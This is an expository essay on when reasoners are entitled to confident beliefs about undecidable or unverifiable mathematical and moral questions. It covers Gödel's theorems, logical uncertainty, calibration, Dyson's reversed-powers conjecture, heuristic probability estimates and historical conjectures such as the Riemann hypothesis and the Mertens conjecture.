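# Confident beliefs about undecidable and unverifiable questions: when learned reasoners are entitled to them

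## What it means to believe something that cannot be checked

People are often confident about matters that no proof or observation can settle. Many mathematicians trust that the axioms of set theory will never lead to a contradiction, many people are sure which moral theory is right, and a language model will answer questions on both subjects in the same assured tone. Such confidence may be sound, or it may be an accident of how someone learned to think. This uncertainty arises for any *learned reasoner*, meaning a person, algorithm or AI model that learned to form beliefs through feedback on past cases. The feedback comes only from cases with known answers, but the reasoner applies the same habits to cases without them.

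"Cannot be checked" can describe many kinds of questions, such as whether the 12-trillionth decimal digit of pi is a 5, whether the standard axioms of set theory are consistent (free of contradiction), and whether average utilitarianism is true. Average utilitarianism is the moral theory that one outcome is better than another exactly when the people in the first are better off on average.

Nobody can answer any of these questions in their head, though anybody might have a hunch about each. Yee and Kondo's *12.1 Trillion Digits of Pi* describes a computation that ran for 94 days in 2013, followed by a 46-hour check with a different formula, and the digit is indeed a 5. Somebody could one day show that set theory is inconsistent by deriving a contradiction from its axioms, but if the axioms are consistent, nobody can prove their consistency from the axioms themselves. Philosophers test average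 utilitarianism against imagined populations and their own intuitions, but they have no procedure that both its supporters and critics would accept as settling the matter.

### Proof inside a formal system

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference, both so explicit that a machine can tell whether a sentence is an axiom and whether a step follows a rule. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each either an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier ones, so a machine can check proofs as well. The system is consistent if it never contains proofs of both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it contains a proof of the sentence or of its negation. The systems that matter most for what can and cannot be settled are Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the natural numbers, and ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, which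 are enough for all ordinary mathematics.

Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that any consistent formal system in which one can do a modest amount of arithmetic is incomplete. The argument, as laid out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems*, starts by giving every formula and every proof a code number, which turns claims about provability in a system F into claims about numbers. Gödel then constructed a sentence G for which one can prove, inside F, that

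G is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F.

If G had a proof in F, one could also prove in F that a proof of G exists, and hence, by the equivalence, that G is false. F would then be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it contains no proof of G. To show that F contains no disproof of G either, Gödel needed a slightly stronger assumption, roughly that no false claim that a number with a given property exists can be proved in F. In 1936, J. Barkley Rosser found a different sentence that has neither a proof nor a disproof in F as long as F is consistent.

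The second theorem comes from running part of this argument inside F. One can prove in F that if F is consistent, then G is true. A proof in F of F's own consistency would therefore give a proof of G in F, and no such proof exists if F is consistent. So no consistent system of this kind contains a proof of its own consistency, though a different system may contain one. Gerhard Gentzen proved Peano arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he used a form of induction that goes beyond Peano arithmetic, so his proof helps only those who already trust that form of induction.

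### Unproved, undecidable, unverifiable

A sentence is undecidable in a system, or independent of it, when the system contains neither a proof nor a disproof of it. The system matters, because any sentence becomes provable once it is added as an axiom. A less trivial example is Goodstein's theorem, the claim that certain sequences of whole numbers, which can grow enormous, always come back down to zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 by methods stronger than Peano arithmetic, and in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic alone is too weak to prove it. So the theorem is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, yet mathematicians know that it is true. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about how many real numbers there are, is independent of ZFC, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no indication at all of whether it is true, false or neither.

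Being unproved is different from being undecidable, because a statement stops being unproved once someone proves it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave the Riemann hypothesis and the twin prime conjecture as examples of unproved statements with plenty of evidence behind them. The Riemann hypothesis is no longer an example, since Levent Alpöge announced a proof on 20 November 2026 (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). A proof does not change a statement's independence from a weaker system, so Goodstein's theorem, though proved, is still undecidable in Peano arithmetic.

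A question is unverifiable when no available proof, computation or observation would settle it. *The price of mathematical scepticism* (Levy, 2022) gives the example of whether Cleopatra ate an even number of grapes. That question involves no formal system, and nobody will ever find out the answer. The digit of pi in position 10<sup>100</sup> is unverifiable for a different reason. A routine calculation would settle it, so it is decidable even in quite weak systems of arithmetic, but by any known method the calculation is too long for any computer people could build.

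Often nobody knows which of these labels apply to a famous open problem. The computer scientist Aaronson (2018) remarked in the comments on his blog post *Incompleteness ex machina* that, outside transfinite set theory, nobody still knew whether any major open problem was undecidable in Gödel's sense.

### Claims about every number

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Logicians call this a universal claim, or Pi-1 sentence, because it says that every number passes a certain mechanical test. One failure would refute it, but no finite number of passes would prove it. Oliveira e Silva, Herzog and Pardi checked every case up to 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, which *A Lock-Free, Fully GPU-Resident Architecture for the Verification of Goldbach's Conjecture* (2026) still treats as the benchmark. Li and Liu (2026) proved a related theorem in *6 powers of 2 in the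 Linnik–Goldbach problem*, that every sufficiently large even number is the sum of two primes and at most six powers of two. Neither result rules out a counterexample to Goldbach near 10<sup>30</sup>.

Some universal claims must be true if they are undecidable. If Goldbach's conjecture is false, some even number is a counterexample, and the finite calculation that shows this is a disproof in Peano arithmetic. So if the conjecture is undecidable in Peano arithmetic, it is true, and anyone who proved it undecidable there would also have proved the conjecture. The consistency of ZFC is also a universal claim, that no number codes a derivation of 0 = 1 from the axioms, and Levy treats such statements as no different in kind from statements about primes.

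The twin prime conjecture is that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, as 11 and 13 do. Equivalently, for every number n there is a larger number m such that m and m + 2 are both prime. A claim of the form "for every number there is another that passes the test" is a Pi-2 sentence, and finite checking can neither prove nor refute it. Finding a new pair doesn't show that there are more beyond it, and a long stretch without pairs doesn't rule out another further on. Showing that the conjecture is undecidable wouldn't show that it is true either, because a false Pi-2 claim need not have a finite disproof.

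Theorems close to an unproved conjecture are also hard to weigh as evidence for it. Yitang Zhang proved in 2013 that infinitely many pairs of primes lie within 70 million of each other, and by 2014 other mathematicians had lowered the bound to 246. In September 2026 the statistician Weijie Su, working with an OpenAI model, lowered it to 186. A bound of 2 would prove the twin prime conjecture, but in *孪生素数间隙刷新至186！苏炜杰独家解读* (韩, 2026), Su described a structural obstacle that keeps current methods from reaching 2 and that finer optimisation of the numbers will not remove.

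### Credence, and doubt about logical facts

How much, Garrabrant and colleagues ask, should Zhang's bound raise one's confidence in the twin prime conjecture? To answer with a number one needs credences, degrees of belief expressed as probabilities between 0 and 1. Mathematicians and computer scientists do talk this way. Aaronson put his credence in P ≠ NP at about 98%. (This is the claim that some problems have solutions that a computer can check quickly but cannot find quickly.)

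Ordinary probability theory has no place for that 98%. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. Then φ follows from basic arithmetic, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. One law of probability is that if A implies B, then Pr(A) ≤ Pr(B). Therefore

Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1.

If φ is false, the same reasoning applied to its negation shows that Pr(φ) must be 0. A sensible credence in φ for someone who has not done the calculation is 10%, but the laws rule that out whether φ is true or false. A perfect Bayesian, whose credences obey these laws exactly, must be as sure of every theorem as of 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience, and I. J. Good had noticed the problem by 1950.

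The usual betting argument for the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a package of bets, called a "Dutch book", that loses money in every possible case. This does not help with mathematical questions, because even a reasonable bet can turn out to be a Dutch book. A bookmaker who has peeked at a coin will win a bet on it, but the bet is not a Dutch book, since there is a possible case in which the coin landed the other way. A digit of pi, however, is the same in every possible case. Suppose you sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if a certain digit is a 5. If it is a 5, you lose in every possible case, and a bookmaker could find this out beforehand by calculating the digit. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with this point and conclude that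 avoiding every such bet requires logical omniscience.

Neither an undecidable sentence nor its negation follows from the axioms, so the laws of probability allow an ideal reasoner any credence in it. A perfect Bayesian who starts from ZFC is certain of every theorem, however deep, but can assign any probability to the continuum hypothesis. Real reasoners need a standard for doubting theorems they have not yet proved. One proposal is the logical inductor, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits from it.

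A simpler standard is calibration, the agreement between stated probability and frequency of truth. A forecaster who gives each of ten claims a credence of 80% is well calibrated on them if eight turn out true, and looks overconfident if only five do. But ten is a small sample. If the claims are independent, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster gets exactly eight right only about 30% of the time, and five or fewer about 3% of the time. Good calibration also doesn't require much knowledge, since someone who gives 10% to "this digit of pi is a 7" for digit after digit will be very well calibrated without knowing any of the digits.

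Calibration is a property of a set of claims, so checking the calibration of a credence in one unsettled claim requires grouping it with others. Aaronson at first put his credence that e + π is irrational at 99.99999%. When the mathematician Joshua Zelinsky questioned the figure, Aaronson cut it to 99.99%, reasoning that if he answered 10,000 questions that seemed equally obvious, he would get at least one wrong.

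### Four questions for a confident belief

Four questions help determine whether a reasoner is entitled to its confidence. They are a working tool, not a settled theory.

A credence can be right only if there is a fact for it to be right about. Levy gives readers a list of sentences, asks them to suppose that nobody will ever convincingly prove or refute any of them, and then asks which are still definitely true or false. The list includes a sentence about Cleopatra's grapes, Goldbach's conjecture restricted to numbers below an enormous bound, the full conjecture, and the continuum hypothesis. Ultrafinitists doubt that the sentences are definitely true or false from the restricted conjecture onwards, finitists from the full conjecture onwards, and others only when the sentences concern sets of sets of numbers. Levy holds that permanent ignorance is no argument against there being a fact,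 which is hard to deny in the case of Cleopatra's grapes.

The evidence a reasoner learned from may not depend on the fact its belief is about. The surviving records of Cleopatra's life would presumably read the same if she had eaten one more grape. The computer search for counterexamples to Goldbach's conjecture would have found any below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but its results would be the same if the first one lay above that limit.

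Would a learned reasoner's confidence have differed if its method were bad? A pupil whose teacher shares her mistake gets full marks and becomes more confident in it. Something similar can happen to experts. A common argument for the consistency of set theory is that clever people have worked with it for years and found no contradiction. Levy cites the set theorist Joel David Hamkins's reply that clever people had also tried and failed to refute the denial of Fermat's Last Theorem until Andrew Wiles succeeded.

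A method's record on similar questions with known answers can support a belief that cannot be checked. Giving each possible digit one chance in ten has worked well over trillions of known digits of pi. This supports a credence of 10% that the digit in position 10<sup>100</sup> is a 9, even though nothing anyone has learned depends on that particular digit. A credence of 99% would need much more support. The known questions may not be similar enough, however. A learner can apply a pattern to cases where what made it reliable no longer holds, which is called spurious generalization, and this can't be detected from its past scores.

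Levy would not accept these tests. For Levy, doubt is the default, and only proof or intuition justifies belief. Inductive evidence, including a track record, never does, even for the claim that the next unchecked even number is a sum of two primes. Distinguishing outright belief from high credence resolves some of the disagreement, but not all of it, because trusting a proof on the grounds that a computer or a colleague has checked it is also inductive. Levy notes this objection but sets it aside.

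The consistency of ZFC does fairly well on the first two questions. Anyone who accepts that there are facts about all the natural numbers should accept that there is a fact about whether ZFC is consistent. Someone would probably have found a short contradiction by now, though perhaps not a very long one. Average utilitarianism has trouble with the first question, because philosophers dispute whether there is a moral fact for it to match. It is also unclear what could serve as known answers for the test. Even the near-universal agreement that slavery is wrong comes from the same kind of moral judgment that the test is supposed to score.

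## Dyson's conjecture: near-certainty from counting chances

In 2005 the website Edge asked scientists and other thinkers what they believed to be true but could not prove. The physicist Freeman Dyson answered that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five (5, 25, 125, 625 and so on). For example, reversing 131,072, a power of two, gives 270,131, which is not a power of five. Dyson also claimed that nobody can prove the general claim.

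The conjecture is a universal claim, like Goldbach's. Dyson's confidence in it came from an estimate rather than from extensive testing. He calculated that if the digits of large powers of two behave as if they were random, there should be almost no failures.

### The estimate

A power of two never ends in 0, so it has the same number of digits when reversed, and a power of two with d digits can only match a power of five with d digits. On average there are log 10 / log 2 ≈ 3.32 powers of two of each length and log 10 / log 5 ≈ 1.43 powers of five. There are 9 × 10<sup>d−1</sup> whole numbers with d digits. If a reversed power of two is equally likely to be any of them, the expected number of matches of length d is

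3.32 × 1.43 / (9 × 10<sup>d−1</sup>) ≈ 0.53 / 10<sup>d−1</sup>.

The powers of two below a billion are easy to check by hand. Every power of five ends in 5, so the reversal of a power of two can be a power of five only if the power of two begins with 5. Three of them do: 512, 524,288 and 536,870,912. Their reversals end in 215, 425 and 635, but every power of five from 125 onwards ends in 125 or 625, so none of the reversals is a power of five.

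That leaves lengths of ten digits or more. Adding up the expected matches gives

0.53 × (10<sup>−9</sup> + 10<sup>−10</sup> + 10<sup>−11</sup> + …) ≈ 5.9 × 10<sup>−10</sup>,

or about six in ten billion. The probability of at least one match cannot be higher than the expected number of matches, so this agrees with Dyson's figure of less than one in a billion.

Nine-tenths of the sum comes from the ten-digit numbers. None of the four ten-digit powers of two begins with 5, so ruling them out lowers the estimate to about six in a hundred billion. *Dyson Statements that Are Likely to Be True but Unprovable* (Calude, 2018) includes a short program that tests the exponents below 100,000. Once those are ruled out too, the same sum gives a chance of less than one in 10<sup>30,000</sup>.

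### What the probability means

The digits of a power of two are fully determined. Either some reversed power of two is a power of five or none is, and Calude asks what probability Dyson was using to measure the "chance".

One answer is that it is a credence, like the 10% we give to an uncalculated digit of pi being 7, and that it rests on knowing nothing that distinguishes this question from many similar ones.

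Gowers (2023), in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?*, argues instead that when mathematicians attach probabilities to unproved statements, they are talking less about truth than about whether reasons for the statements are likely to exist. A "no-miracle" principle connects the two by ruling out surprising truths that hold for no reason. It would be surprising if reversing the digits of a power of two gave a power of five, and nobody knows of any reason why that would happen.

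On either reading, the figure of six in ten billion depends on the assumption that the digits behave randomly with respect to this question. It does not include the chance that the assumption is wrong.

### Independent until a reason appears

Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022) study the assumption behind such estimates in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Suppose someone has estimated the probabilities of A and B but knows nothing about how A and B are related. Under the presumption of independence, they multiply the two estimates and use the result as the probability that both are true, until they find a reason to change it.

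The main example is twin primes. A random number up to N is prime with probability about 1/ln N, so if "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" are independent, there should be about N/(ln N)<sup>2</sup> pairs up to N. This grows without limit, so the estimated probability that there are infinitely many pairs is 1. The same reasoning fails for x and x + 1. It predicts infinitely many pairs of primes, but the only pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even.

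Christiano and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of uncertainty. The first is that chance may produce unusually many or few matches, which the calculated probability already takes into account. The second is that somebody may notice a connection that changes the whole estimate. Even a calculated probability of 1 does not take this into account. For twin primes, the connections people have noticed so far raise the expected number of pairs by only about 30% in total.

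They also work through Fermat's Last Theorem, that no nth power is the sum of two nth powers when n is above 2. For n = 4, the presumption of independence gives a 2.8% chance that a<sup>4</sup> + b<sup>4</sup> = c<sup>4</sup> has a solution. Checking the case where the larger of a and b is 6 finds no solution, which lowers the estimate to 2.3%. Any solution with a common factor is a multiple of a smaller one, so once the smaller cases have been ruled out, only solutions without a common factor remain possible, and the estimate falls to 1.4%. Fourth powers and sums of fourth powers are both more common near the lower end of the range in which they could be equal, which raises it to 1.7%. Both also leave certain remainders more often when divided by 5, which raises it to 2.2%. Checking a modest number of further cases then lowers it to about 0.01%.

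For n = 3 the revision is far more drastic. The estimate predicts that solutions almost certainly exist but are rare, with about three expected among numbers up to a million. A search finds none, which would happen by chance with a probability of about 5%. A better explanation is that a formula turns any solution into a larger one, and analysis shows that every large solution would have to come from a smaller one in this way. So if there are no small solutions, there are none at all, and the probability of a solution drops from 1 to 0.

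Dyson's estimate can be revised in the same way. Lipton and Regan (2014), in *A Challenge From Dyson*, point out that the last digits of powers of five are far from random. Of the 100,000 possible five-digit endings, only eight occur among the larger powers of five. This makes it easy to rule out most powers of two from their first few digits, but it hardly changes the expected number of matches. A random five-digit ending has 8 chances in 100,000 of being one of the eight, and then about 1 chance in 8 of being the right one for a given power of five, so the chance of a match is still about 1 in 100,000. The first digits of powers of two aren't quite random either. To match a power of five above 5, a power of two must begin with 52, and only 0.83% of them do, compared with the 1% that the estimate assumed. Correcting for this lowers the estimate from six in ten billion to about five in ten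 billion.

A person can make these adjustments by judgment, but nobody has written down general rules for them. Christiano and colleagues list six properties that a program for combining such arguments should have, and know of no program that has them all. The hard part is getting a program to accept good arguments without also accepting spurious ones.

### Doubling without carrying, and the fate of 8

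Aaronson (2026), in *The Trevisan Award and the Decimal Digits of Powers of 2*, applies the same reasoning to a question from his son: which powers of two can you double without carrying a digit? The numbers 1, 2, 4, 32 and 1,024 work, and Aaronson conjectured that there are no others. Only the digits 0 to 4 double without a carry, and 2<sup>n</sup> has about 0.3n digits, so the chance that 2<sup>n</sup> works is about (1/2)<sup>0.3n</sup>. The sum of these chances over every n above 1,000 is roughly one in 10<sup>90</sup>.

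The digits here also follow patterns. Multiplying a number that ends in 8 by 16 gives another number that ends in 8, so 2<sup>3</sup>, 2<sup>7</sup>, 2<sup>11</sup> and so on all end in 8, and doubling any of them requires a carry. This rules out a quarter of all exponents. Paul Crowley used many such patterns to check every exponent up to 10<sup>21</sup> in 40 minutes on a 128-core machine. Aaronson also proves that some power of two begins with a googolplex of digits that double without carrying (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10<sup>100</sup> zeros), and that some power of two ends with that many. But nobody knows how to control the digits in the middle.

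Conway (2013), in *On Unsettleable Arithmetical Problems*, describes a case that involves no digits. The rule multiplies an even whole number by 3/2, and multiplies an odd one by 3/4 and rounds to the nearest whole number. Applying it repeatedly from 8 gives 12, 18, 27, 20, 30, 45, 34 and so on. The question is whether the sequence ever returns to 8.

If large numbers in the sequence are odd and even equally often, the sequence grows by a factor of about 1.06 per step on average. Conway followed it from 8 until it passed 10<sup>5000</sup>, and thought that nobody could seriously believe it would come back. He suggested calling such claims "probvious", short for "probabilistically obvious".

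Conway also reported that the sequence from 82 at one point falls by a factor of about 76,000 over 227 steps, when it should have grown by a factor of about 500,000. He admitted that this casts some doubt on the argument. The fall isn't very strong evidence against the argument, because he had plotted six sequences for 40,000 steps each. On the random model, the chance of so deep a fall over any given 227 steps is about two in a million, but it could have started at well over 200,000 places. Over longer runs the curves became much smoother, as the model predicts.

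### Does randomness make a claim unprovable?

Dyson also argued that his conjecture has no proof. He reasoned that any proof would have to use some non-random property of the digits, and that if the digits are random, they have no such property. The conjecture would then be true only because the odds favour it.

A variant of Dyson's own example, that the reverse of a power of two is never a power of *three*, shows what is wrong with this. The same counting, with an average of 2.10 powers of three of each length, gives about 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ expected matches among numbers with ten or more digits. But this variant has a short proof. A number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is, and reversing a number doesn't change that sum. So the reverse of a power of three is divisible by 3 and can't be a power of two.

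Dyson mentioned this exception and explained that divisibility by three is a non-random property of the digits. But both versions use the same powers of two, with the same random-looking digits. One version is provable because of a relation between the two sequences that a count of chances leaves out. To conclude that the version with powers of five is unprovable, one would need to know that no such relation exists there, and the apparent randomness of the digits can't establish that.

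Unprovability is also relative to a formal system, and Dyson did not name one. Calude asks separately whether the conjecture is true and whether it is unprovable in ZFC. As with Goldbach's conjecture, a proof that it is undecidable in ZFC would also show that it is true. Nobody has offered such a proof, which would have to use assumptions beyond ZFC unless ZFC is inconsistent.

Conway gives an example of a real proof of this kind. He constructed a number game with a list of 24 fractions. At each step, the player multiplies the current number by the first fraction on the list that gives a whole number. With a suitable starting number, the game carries out a computer search for a contradiction in a chosen set of axioms, and it reaches 1 exactly when the search finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the game never reaches 1, and by Gödel's second theorem nobody can prove this from those axioms.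 Nobody has found a similar link between consistency and either Dyson's conjecture or the sequence from 8.

Conway made an argument much like Dyson's about the sequence from 8. He argued that the sequence has a tiny but positive probability of returning after an enormous number of steps, and that without a reason why it shouldn't, we shouldn't expect a proof that it doesn't. He did not claim to have proved that no proof exists, and even suggested that this unprovability is itself unprovable. But a positive probability under a random model is weak evidence that there is no proof. The model gave Fermat's equation with n = 4 a 2.8% chance of a solution, and there is a proof that it has none. As Aaronson observes, Andrew Wiles's proof of the full theorem depended on a connection with elliptic curves and had nothing to do with the statistical argument.

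Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a sequence behaves randomly enough. Aaronson cites James Maynard's theorem that, for each digit from 0 to 9, infinitely many primes lack that digit, as one would expect if their digits were random. Powers of two are much scarcer than primes, so such theorems are harder to prove for them. Paul Erdős conjectured in 1979 that every power of two above 2<sup>8</sup> has a 2 among its base-3 digits. *Repunit Coordinates for the Erdős Ternary-Digit Problem* (Idowu, 2026) reports that a computer search has confirmed this for exponents up to about 5.9 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

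Yu (2026) worked with several AI models on *Ternary expansions of $2^n$*, a paper about how many exceptions there could be. An older theorem allowed at most about N<sup>0.631</sup> exceptions among the exponents up to N. Yu proved that a related set of exponents is spread out much as a random set would be, and used this to lower the limit to about N<sup>0.605</sup>. This is still far from Erdős's conjecture, which requires the number of exceptions to stop growing altogether.

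No proof of Dyson's conjecture had appeared by December 2026. Aaronson still listed it as unproved in May, together with his son's conjecture and Erdős's, and Yu described Erdős's conjecture as open in November. I know of no proof about Conway's sequence either.

The Collatz conjecture, a close relative of Conway's problem, is also still open, according to ProofAtlas, a site for AI-assisted mathematics. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve even numbers and replace each odd number n with 3n + 1. ProofAtlas lists a September 2026 manuscript which shows that a positive fraction of starting numbers reach 1 quickly. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the full conjecture that the proof checker Lean accepted, but it worked only by exploiting a bug, as skybrian relates in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. According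 to the release notes for Lean (2026), the bug, now fixed, could make Lean accept a proof of any statement.

### The risk of hidden structure

The main objection to Dyson's confidence in the conjecture is that the digits might be related in some way that nobody has noticed. A reader of Lipton and Regan's post compared Dyson's problem with a test for prime numbers based on a theorem of Fermat's. Most composite numbers fail the test quickly, but some, called Carmichael numbers, resist it for reasons that have nothing to do with luck, so a number that keeps passing is not necessarily prime. The reader agreed that a match by chance was extremely unlikely, but was unsure whether Dyson's problem had similar exceptions.

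Lipton and Regan replied that Dyson could say there should be no real connection between a number being a power of two and its reversal being a power of five. But they conceded that 2 × 5 = 10 makes a connection plausible. The numbers 2<sup>n</sup> and 5<sup>n</sup> are certainly connected, since they multiply to give 1 followed by n zeros. But 5<sup>n</sup> has more than twice as many digits as 2<sup>n</sup> once n is large, so the two can't be reversals of each other. A match would need two different exponents, which this simple relation doesn't cover.

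It also matters whether a hidden relation would prevent a match or produce one. A relation like the divisibility rule for powers of three, which makes a match impossible, would make Dyson's conjecture safer, while only one that produced a match could make it false. This can happen in similar problems. For example, Yu notes that Erdős's conjecture fails completely if powers of three replace powers of two, because a power of three in base 3 is a 1 followed by zeros. Anyone who wrote out the first few cases would see this. A relation that produced its first match only among enormous numbers would be much harder to notice, and some conjectures in number theory have failed only far beyond the range of early checks.

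Credence in Dyson's conjecture should therefore be less extreme than his calculation suggests. Suppose someone gives one chance in 100,000 to a hidden relation that produces a match. Their credence should then be about 99.999%, and it makes almost no difference whether the chance of an accidental match is six in ten billion or one in 10<sup>30,000</sup>. Proofs have a similar limit. Conway remarked that the proportion of published proofs containing fallacies is far greater than the tiny probabilities in Conway's own argument. The one in 100,000 is only a guess, and counting digits cannot improve it. A record of how often arguments of this kind have turned out to be wrong would be better evidence.

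## Conjectures that were believed first and settled later

The nearest thing to such a record is the list of conjectures that mathematicians believed or doubted for years before somebody settled them. Many of their opinions are in print, with reasons, so anyone can now compare them with the answers, although nobody set this up as a test.

### The Riemann hypothesis

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2<sup>s</sup> + 1/3<sup>s</sup> + …, which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which this sum has no finite value. He hypothesized that every zero of the function with real part between 0 and 1 has real part 1/2. These zeros determine how irregularly the primes are distributed. The hypothesis is equivalent to the claim that the number of primes up to x differs from a smooth estimate, the logarithmic integral li(x), by at most a fixed multiple of √x ln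 x.

Riemann called his hypothesis "very likely". Most mathematicians still agreed in 2026, according to Scientific American's *Do you think the Riemann Hypothesis is true?*, a discussion page that also included the question of whether it might never be provable. But Ivić's *On some reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis* repeats the folklore that J. E. Littlewood and Paul Turán thought it false.

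The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found with the company's AI model Claude consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the communities behind Lean and its shared mathematics library, Mathlib, certified the proof a day after its release. By then, dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the right statement, and checkers written in several programming languages had accepted it. A bug like the one behind July's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture would have to affect all of these checkers to let a false proof through. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes further checks and notes that the proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, close relatives of the zeta function.

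The majority was right, but its best-known evidence was weak. Ivić called the numerical evidence perhaps the most important concrete reason to believe the Riemann Hypothesis when people had checked 1.5 billion zeros. By 2022, the count had passed 12.3 trillion. Farmer (2022) defended the hypothesis against its critics in *Currently there are no reasons to doubt the Riemann Hypothesis*, yet described such calculations as minuscule on an absolute scale.

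The reason is that the zeta function changes its behaviour so slowly. Let S(t) be the gap between the actual number of zeros up to height t and a smooth formula for it. Andrew Odlyzko, who had calculated many of the zeros, warned that the function's true nature was unlikely to show until S(t) was routinely over 100. The largest value Farmer could report was 3.345. For S(t) to be routinely over 100, t would need so many digits that the count of those digits would itself be thousands of digits long.

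A theoretical reason for belief has held up better. In the 1940s André Weil proved an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite fields, where functions on a curve take the place of whole numbers, and many mathematicians took this as evidence for the original. The new proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's later proof of the analogue. Random matrix theory, which describes the statistics of the zeros very well, seems to have contributed less. Ivić recalls a remark from the 1990s that its methods were already on the way to proving the hypothesis, but the outline in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) relies on automorphic forms and Galois representations instead.

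This judgment of the reasons is provisional, because people are still trying to understand the proof. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof reduces the hypothesis to thirteen other claims but does not fully prove any of them.

### The reasons for doubt

One of Ivić's reasons for doubting the Riemann hypothesis was the Lehmer phenomenon. Along the critical line, the zeta function corresponds to a real-valued graph that crosses the axis at its zeros. Sometimes the graph barely crosses before it turns back, and Odlyzko had found 1,976 of these narrow crossings in one block of zeros. If the graph ever turned back without crossing, except near the very start, the hypothesis would be false. But narrow crossings should also happen if the hypothesis is true, whenever two zeros lie near each other, so they were weak evidence against it.

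The Davenport–Heilbronn function looked more worrying. It has a symmetry like the zeta function's and infinitely many zeros on the line, but it also has zeros off the line, one at a height of only 85.7. Ivić thought that the existence of such a similar function counted against the hypothesis. Farmer replied that the function is a weighted sum of two L-functions and, unlike them, does not factor into a product over the primes. Where one L-function is much larger than the other, the sum behaves like the larger one, but where they are about equal in size, the sum can have zeros off the line. The new proof supports Farmer, since it shows that both L-functions obey their versions of the hypothesis even though the weighted sum does not.

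Sums like this also show that the share of zeros on the line is weak evidence about whether all of them lie there. Enrico Bombieri and Dennis Hejhal proved that, under some extra assumptions, 100% of the zeros of such a sum lie on the line in the limit, even though some lie off it. In August 2026 Claude raised the proven share for the zeta function from 41.6% to 67.2%, according to Channel Insider's *Unreleased Claude Model Makes Breakthrough on 167-Year-Old Math Problem*. Anthropic did not expect those techniques to lead to a proof of the hypothesis, and the proof came three months later by a different route.

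Ivić also extrapolated from two values. For the integral of the square of the zeta function's size along the line up to height T, the best possible error in the known formula is thought to be about T<sup>1/4</sup>. For the fourth power it is about T<sup>1/2</sup>. Continuing the pattern gives T<sup>k/4</sup> for the power 2k, which would make the Riemann hypothesis false. Farmer pointed out that the exponent 3/4 − 2<sup>−k</sup> fits the same two values without contradicting the hypothesis. The proof rules out Ivić's pattern from the tenth power onwards, because the hypothesis implies that the error is never much larger than T. Farmer admitted to a similar mistake in the other direction. He and colleagues had conjectured that the exponent is 1/2 in great generality, but later work found exceptions.

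### Three patterns that broke

Ivić was right to distrust numerical evidence about primes. Gauss had noticed that π(x), the number of primes up to x, is smaller than li(x), and this is true for every x at which anyone has calculated both. But Littlewood proved in 1914 that π(x) overtakes li(x) infinitely often. Te Riele later showed that this first happens below 6.69 × 10<sup>370</sup>, and more recent calculations suggest that the first crossing is near 1.4 × 10<sup>316</sup>.

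Riemann's work explains both the pattern and its failure. The logarithmic integral estimates a count in which each prime counts as 1, the square of a prime as 1/2, the cube as 1/3 and so on. The primes alone fall short of this by about half the number of primes up to √x, or roughly √x / ln x. Waves are superimposed on this steady shortfall, one for each zero of the zeta function above the real axis. The largest wave, from the lowest zero, swings by only about 14% of the shortfall. Even if the twenty largest waves peaked together, they would add up to only 98% of it.

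So π(x) can overtake li(x) only when many waves line up. Each wave repeats whenever x grows by a fixed factor, about 1.56 for the largest wave. A thousand cycles of that wave require multiplying x by 1.56 a thousand times, and checking every x up to 10<sup>19</sup> covers fewer than a hundred cycles.

George Pólya's conjecture of 1919 failed much sooner. He proposed that, for every x from 2 upwards, at least half of the whole numbers from 1 to x have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats (12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three). He checked this up to about 1,500. In 1958 Brian Haselgrove proved that it fails somewhere, without finding a specific counterexample, and in 1980 Minoru Tanaka showed that the smallest counterexample is 906,150,257.

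The numerical evidence was misleading here for a similar reason. Numbers with an odd number of prime factors have a built-in lead averaging about 0.68√x, and the zeros again add waves. At 906,150,257 the waves cancel the lead for the first time. Numbers with an even number of prime factors then stay ahead for most of the next 340,000 or so integers before falling behind again.

The Mertens conjecture concerns a running total, M(x), over the positive whole numbers up to x. Numbers divisible by a square larger than 1 are left out. Each remaining number adds 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and subtracts 1 if it has an odd number. In 1897 Franz Mertens proposed, from numerical evidence, that M(x) always stays strictly between −√x and √x once x is above 1. Odlyzko and te Riele refuted this in 1985. They calculated 2,000 zeros of the Riemann zeta function to about a hundred digits each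 and used them to show that the waves these zeros contribute to M(x) line up often enough to push it beyond both limits. Their proof did not identify a specific x where this happens, and direct calculation up to 10<sup>16</sup> has found none.

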